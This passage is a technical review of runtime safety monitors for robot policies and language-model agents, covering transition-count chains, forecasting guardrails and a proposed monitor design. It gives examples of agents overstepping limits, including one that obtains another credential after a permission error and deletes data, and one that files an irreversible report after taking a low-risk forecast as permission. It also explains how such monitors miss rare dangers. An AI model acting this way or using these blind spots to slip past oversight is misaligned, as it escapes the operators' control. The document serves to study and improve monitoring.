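In theory, ActProbe should be prone to false alarms when a robot has several good ways to act. If a robot is equally likely to choose either of two good grasps 20 cm apart, two successive samples would differ by 0 or 20 cm at random. Yet when Huang and colleagues swapped in other measures of disagreement, plain squared difference worked best. On unfamiliar tasks it scored 72.1%, against 66.3% for STAC's distance and 62.7% for FIPER's entropy. Their reproduction of the full FIPER scored 71.0%. Perhaps the robots in these tests seldom had more than one likely action.

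### Do robot policies really have several modes?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that capturing several modes is not why generative policies succeed. On 28 common benchmarks, they compared generative policies with regression policies, which output one action and are trained on squared error. Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policies better network designs. When both kinds of policy used the same design, regression fell more than 5% behind on only a handful of tasks, most of which need high precision.

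They then ran three tests for hidden modes:

1. They sampled many actions in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as a T-shaped block that the robot could approach equally well from the left or right. The samples formed a single cluster, and in PushT they all went to the same side.
2. They had the robot carry out the mean of 64 sampled actions. If the samples had fallen into two distant groups, the mean should often have failed. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in PushT, from 99% to 97% in a simulated kitchen and from 80% to 76% in a task that involves hanging a tool.
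3. They retrained the tool-hanging policies on demonstrations from a deterministic policy, which always acts the same way in the same situation. The generative policy still won, by 72% to 64%.

The third test is weaker evidence than the other two. With the original human demonstrations, the scores were 78% and 58%, so removing the variety cut the gap from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden variety may remain in the human data. Their main claim is that variety can't explain the whole gap, and the remaining 8 points support this claim.

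Their own explanation is that generative policies refine each action over several steps and train with added noise. A deterministic policy with just two refinement steps performed about as well as the generative ones. They do not dispute that averaging is harmful when there really are multiple modes.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, grouped similar situations in the demonstrations and estimated how many distinct kinds of action followed. The average was between 1.0 and 1.1 for PushT and two other popular benchmarks, and at most 1.23 for the kitchen. For a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, it was 2.27 over the longer of two planning horizons. On that task, a regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded, while a policy that had collapsed to one grasp succeeded 85% of the time.

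A robot can average close to one good option per situation and still face a few important choices. If it has two options in 5% of situations and one everywhere else, the average is 1.05. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that the need for several modes is concentrated at such decision points.

Training can also suppress a mode. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that an ordinary generative policy used the rarer approach in 2.4% of PushT runs. A change to the training method raised this to 35%, while the average task score rose from 95.2% to 95.4%. So a benchmark score may not show whether a policy has a second mode.

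### What this means for a monitor

If most policies settle on one plan in each situation, false alarms caused by a robot having several good plans are rarer than the designs of STAC and FIPER imply. A team can check this by sampling a few hundred action chunks at the moments when its robot has a choice. If the chunks sampled at each moment form one cluster, comparing successive chunks, which takes little compute, may be enough. The team should repeat the check after retraining the policy.

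A robot whose possible actions form one cluster in each situation can still complete a task in several ways. In the simulated kitchen, Pan and colleagues found that deterministic policies completed the chores in about as many different orders as generative ones did, because small differences in what the robot saw led to different choices. A monitor that compared each run with the average successful run would still raise false alarms, and one with a poorer view of the scene than the robot's would still need to forecast several futures.

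The tests also measure only task success, so they provide little evidence about rare dangerous modes. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a harmful movement 20 cm from its usual one. Including that movement in the mean shifts the hand by only 2 mm, so the second test would not detect it. Pan and colleagues also leave open how their findings apply to large-scale pretraining and long-term planning, and how much variety appears when one policy learns many tasks.

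STAC, FIPER and ActProbe all look for signs that a policy is uncertain or behaving unusually, but none of them checks what the planned movement would do. Since STAC and FIPER already sample dozens or hundreds of chunks, a monitor could test each one against a safety rule, such as keeping the hand away from people, and report the share that break it. A set of 256 samples would include a 1% mode at least once 92% of the time, but a set of 32 would include it only 28% of the time. In the box task, a chunk covers 3.2 seconds, so detecting harm that takes longer to develop would require a longer forecast. None of these papers tested such a check.

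## Monitoring language-model agents by predicting their next steps

The robot monitors predict only a few seconds ahead. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps between a harmless-looking choice and the resulting harm, so its monitor has to predict further ahead. One way is to reduce recorded runs to a few simple states and count how often each state follows another. Another is to have a language model predict the consequences of a proposed action.

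### Counting transitions

ProbGuard, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, counts transitions between states. Its designer defines a state by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. For the household robot's stove rule, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The three answers give at most eight states, and the monitor ignores everything else about the run.

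The next step is to run the agent many times, translate each run into a sequence of states and count the transitions. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The probability $f(s)$ that the agent stays safe from state $s$ onward is then

$$f(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,f(s'),$$

where $f$ is 0 for the unsafe state and 1 for a task that has ended safely.

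Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. It has a 70% chance of finishing cooking and switching the stove off, and a 30% chance of leaving the kitchen first. Each time it leaves, it has a 62% chance of returning in time. If $k$ is the probability that the robot stays safe when it starts in the kitchen with the stove on, then $k=0.7+0.3\times0.62\,k$, which gives $k=0.86$.

In Wang and colleagues' own stove example, the monitor also calculates a 0.86 probability of no violation. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, giving the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent can then switch off the stove before it leaves. A stricter version of the monitor ends the run instead.

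Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They built the chain from 30 recorded runs of each task.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn if safety is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop if safety is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe behavior and task completion add up to 100%, so apparently every run either broke a rule or finished its task. With warnings, they add up to 62%, which suggests that more than a third of the runs did neither.

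The long warning times come from the driving system Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second ahead. The 38.66-second warning required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%. An alarm that was always on would have given at least as much warning. In the same scenario, the monitor gave 12.57 seconds of warning at the 0.3 threshold.

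### Transitions that nobody recorded

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any transition that is missing from the recorded runs. For household tasks, Wang and colleagues avoid this with smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the designer considers possible:

$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of recorded transitions out of state $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of possible next states.

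Suppose a state has five possible next states, one of which is deletion, and the agent left it 30 times in the recordings without ever moving to deletion. Smoothing gives deletion a probability of 1/35, or 2.9%, entirely because of the imaginary observation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits similar chains to agent runs, treats the smoothed value as the average of a Bayesian estimate and reports an interval around it. Here the 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 10%, so we can't tell from the data whether the probability of deletion is above a 1% alarm threshold.

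Small errors add up when an agent stays in one state for a long time. Suppose a car's monitor updates ten times a second, and the recordings contain 10,000 updates from a state with four possible next states. None of those updates leads to a crash, but smoothing still gives a crash a probability of about one in 10,000 per update. Over 100 seconds in that state, the risk reaches almost 10%. For driving, Wang and colleagues went back to plain counts, which give an unrecorded route to a crash a probability of zero.

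They also derive a formal guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. This guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks, and a weaker one for driving requires 185 to 1,016 runs. They deliberately collected only 30 runs per driving scenario to see whether the monitor would be useful with little data. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. It assumes that the states are good enough, and smoothing cannot add a danger that none of the designer's questions cover.

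### One state, several histories

The way states are defined can reintroduce averaging. If the designer's questions have the same answers for two runs, the chain predicts the same future for both, whatever the agent did earlier or was trying to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly coarse states can bias the estimates, and a made-up example shows how large that bias can be.

Suppose the state is "holds a credential for the server, has not deleted anything." In 90% of the runs that reach it, the user supplied the credential, and 1% of these runs end in a deletion. In the other 10%, the agent found the credential itself after a permission error, and 60% of these runs end in a deletion. The chain gives every run in this state the same risk:

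$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.6=6.9\%.$$

A monitor with a 10% limit would never raise an alarm here, even for agents that are more likely than not to delete something. A calibration check on the state as a whole would not reveal the problem, because 6.9% of the runs that reach it do end in a deletion. Checking whether the user supplied the credential would separate the two groups.

The chain can also join the start of one run to the end of another. For example, an agent might open the backup folder only when making copies and delete files only when clearing logs. If both kinds of run pass through the state "has write access," the chain will predict that an agent making copies may go on to delete files.

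In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) measured this kind of blending in 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They sorted each moment into one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps. The chance was 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging.

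Blending even reversed the order of the levels. Within each category, higher levels carried higher risk. Over all tasks, however, "critical" states had a 29.5% chance of a violation, lower than that of "mild" states, largely because mild states were concentrated in the categories where violations were common.

Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore built a separate chain for each category. Their monitor caught 94.7% of the 38 unsafe test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the 34 safe ones. But the category alone predicts violations almost as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every run in those two categories at the first step, and no others, would catch 96.8% of all unsafe runs and flag 11.7% of safe ones. The result is good evidence for splitting the data by task, but it only weakly supports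 the claim that following the agent's steps improves detection.

The violation rates may also be too high. The software that labeled the runs counted an email as a leak if the agent had read sensitive data before sending it. The software did not check what the email contained.

### Finding blended states

In the SafetyDrift runs, earlier states helped to predict the next one. Predictions from the current state alone were correct 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% from the last two states and 83.6% from the last three. However, a monitor that used two states caught the same share of violations as one that used only the current state.

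*Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes this comparison with a score that rewards a chain for fitting the data and penalizes it for extra parameters. If the one-state chain scores worse, the paper recommends splitting the runs into groups or redefining the states before pooling the counts. In a simulation with 15 sets of runs whose next step depended on two earlier states, this check rejected the one-state chain every time. A second check, which compared the durations of successful runs with the chain's prediction, never rejected it. A chain can therefore predict overall completion times correctly and still be wrong about what follows a particular history.

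Earlier states do not always reveal the difference. If both groups in the credential example had passed through the same states, comparing chains would not distinguish them. Restarting each saved moment twice would still show that the risk varies, because both restarts would end in a deletion 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% if every moment had the same 6.9% risk.

A monitor can also keep a running summary of the history, as DreamGuard does. Each DreamGuard call takes about 25 milliseconds, while guardrails that query a language model often need several seconds. But DreamGuard's long-range score measures how close a known kind of danger seems, not the probability of a violation, because Lin and colleagues trained it toward a target that is 1 at a dangerous step and smaller the further ahead that step is. DreamGuard then merges this score with one for immediate danger, which again hides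 what the danger is.

### Asking a language model what will happen

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that predict the effects of actions, describes three ways to use them to check an agent's choices. The model can accept or reject a single action, rank several candidates, or have the agent reconsider when no candidate is good enough.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combines the first and third for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model receives the task, the current screen, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the action's long-term effect on the task, then lists the policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and must revise its action and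 plan.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of tasks that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages. Task success also rose, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. There is much less evidence on delayed harm, because only 44 of the desktop tasks tested for it and the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of them.

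SafePred describes only one future, so it can leave out a rare danger. If a cleanup command usually removes old logs but deletes the only backup one time in 20, the usual result violates no policy, so the risk score is zero. The score also reflects how serious a violation is rather than how likely it is. In one sample output, an agent is about to abandon its task because of a planted message, and the score of 0.8 does not mean the violation has an 80% chance of happening.

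Sampling several descriptions would help only if they differed. Chen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favors likely wording. If two possible next words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, that setting reduces the 10% to about 0.07%. A team that wants to see unlikely futures would need a higher temperature. Even then, it would be sampling from the forecasting model's predictions, which may differ from what the agent does.

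Token use also rises quickly with the number of forecasts. SafePred increased the average from about 133,000 to 248,000 tokens per task. If every additional forecast used as many tokens as the first, 20 forecasts per action would bring the total to about 2.4 million, 18 times as many as without a guardrail. The actual total would be lower, because several forecasts can share one reading of the prompt and some of the extra tokens go to replanning. Twenty forecasts would have a 64% chance of including a future with a 5% probability, but only an 18% chance of including one with a 1% probability.

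Asking for probabilities takes less compute. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts how a machine-learning program will turn out before anyone runs it, and reports the probability of the most likely outcome and the total probability of all the others. A monitor could ask for a separate probability for each danger in a single call and correct the answers using restarts from saved states.

Letting an agent revise its action until the forecast looks good may also lead it to choose an action whose danger the forecaster failed to predict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a strategy game in which all players move at once. The agent used the model's forecasts to pick the best of several moves. When the model was not given the other players' moves, the predicted benefit grew with the number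 of candidates, but the real benefit did not.

### Do the forecasts make agents safer?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SafePred-style forecasts in digital office work and simulated household tasks. It compared an agent without forecasts, an agent that could request them, and an agent whose actions had to pass a gate based on the forecast. In the main comparison, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster.

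The digital score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, data and the flow of information. The household score is the percentage of runs that completed the task and passed all the safety checks. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Digital: none | Optional | Gate | Household: none | Optional | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
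| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate made all four models safer in the digital tasks, by 3 to 10 points. In the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini. The gate also lowered digital task completion for three of the four models, most for GLM, whose score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On digital tasks, it used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without a forecast (about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000), and on household tasks it used 3.15 times as many.

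Optional forecasts did little, partly because in most tasks the agents didn't request them. Depending on the model, agents requested forecasts in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. In the digital tasks, the agents changed their next action about 90% of the time after a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

### How good the forecasts were

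Zhao and colleagues also had seven models forecast the risk in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. Many forecasts were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions, which can easily happen when such actions are rare.

Several models missed more of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the next step. Recall did not fall steadily, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed fairly stable when it judged the later action directly. Giving the forecasters the full safety rules could improve recall without achieving the best accuracy.

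Part of the decline may come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the single continuation in the recording, so a warning about something the agent might well have done counts as a false alarm if the agent didn't do it. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of breaking a rule three actions from now. A forecaster that always warns is right in 30% of recordings, while one that never warns is right in 70% but has a recall of zero. The best forecast is "30%," but the test allows only a yes or no.

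The timing has to be exact as well. If a forecaster expects an agent to publish private data at the fourth action and the agent does so at the third, the forecast counts as both a missed risk and a false alarm. Both effects get worse further ahead, as the agent's possible futures spread out. Restarting the agent from each recorded state and scoring the forecaster's stated probability of a violation within the next few actions would separate bad forecasts from real uncertainty.

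### What the agents did with the forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by corrupting it. When they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, the Qwen agent's digital safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the forecasts, so that safe actions looked risky and vice versa, its safety score reached 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. With reversed forecasts, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

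Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not use the forecasts faithfully. The unrelated-text test supports a narrower conclusion, because it made only the agent's explanation useless and left the gate with the original judgment of whether the action was risky. The reversed forecasts did corrupt the gate, but the agent completed almost nothing with them and so had few chances to break a rule. The results also varied by model, and unrelated text made Gemini less safe and less effective.

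Another experiment replaced the forecast with a trial run of the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but slightly lowered Qwen's and GLM's. Completion rose slightly for Gemini and GLM and fell for Qwen. A trial run shows what one action does but not what the agent will do next.

A forecast can make things worse. In one run, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it was irreversible. The forecast predicted no risk, and the agent treated this as approval. It filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

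In another, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first, but the strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast risk was 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate let the action through although the strip was still live, and the run failed its safety check.

### A design that keeps rare dangers visible

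A better monitor for the agent with the permission error could work as follows:

1. List the dangerous actions that the agent's permissions allow, such as taking another credential, deleting a volume or sending data outside the company.
2. Give each one a severity score and note whether anyone can undo it.
3. Estimate a separate probability for each one over the next 20 steps or so. One run can contain several dangerous actions, so the probabilities do not have to add up to 100%.
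4. Add an "unlisted" entry for behavior that fits nothing on the list.
5. Update every entry after each step, including tool replies and the monitor's own refusals.

The list might change like this during a job. The numbers are made up but fit the earlier examples, in which 2% of jobs hit a permission error, 10% of these errors lead to a search for another credential, and 1% lead to a deletion.

| Danger | Severity | At the start | After the error | After the agent writes that it will look for another way in |
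|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes another credential | 50 | 0.2% | 10% | 90% |
| Deletes a volume | 1,000, irreversible | 0.02% | 1% | 9% |
| Sends data outside | 1,000, irreversible | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Unlisted | unknown | 1% | 2% | 3% |

After the error, the most likely future is still a request for access, but the list also includes deletion, at 1%. If the monitor's threshold is 0.5% for a light precaution and 5% for a pause, it makes the volume read-only at this point, then pauses the agent one step later and asks a person.

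The probabilities could come from a small classifier trained on restarts from saved states. Its inputs should distinguish states that a simple chain merges, for example by including the type of task, who supplied each credential and which actions the monitor has already blocked. For a danger with too few examples, the team can start from the rate for that type of task and refine it with the rare-event methods. The team can run slower checks, such as a language model's forecast or a trial run in a copy, only when a probability rises sharply.

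The "unlisted" entry can start at the share of recorded runs that contained a kind of behavior seen only once. Most new behavior will be harmless, so a rise in this entry should lead to closer review rather than stopping the run. Each new danger a reviewer finds gets its own row.

Two further rules follow from the failures in Zhao and colleagues' runs. The monitor should lower its estimate of a danger's probability only when something has made the danger less likely, so a failed attempt to switch off a power strip should leave the estimate unchanged. It should also not send the agent low-risk forecasts, because the agent may take them as permission.

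None of these experiments tested the whole design. A team could first run the monitor without letting it intervene and compare its probabilities with what the agent does when restarted from the same steps. The team would then have to repeat the comparison with interventions switched on, since an agent that finds the volume read-only may try something not on the list.
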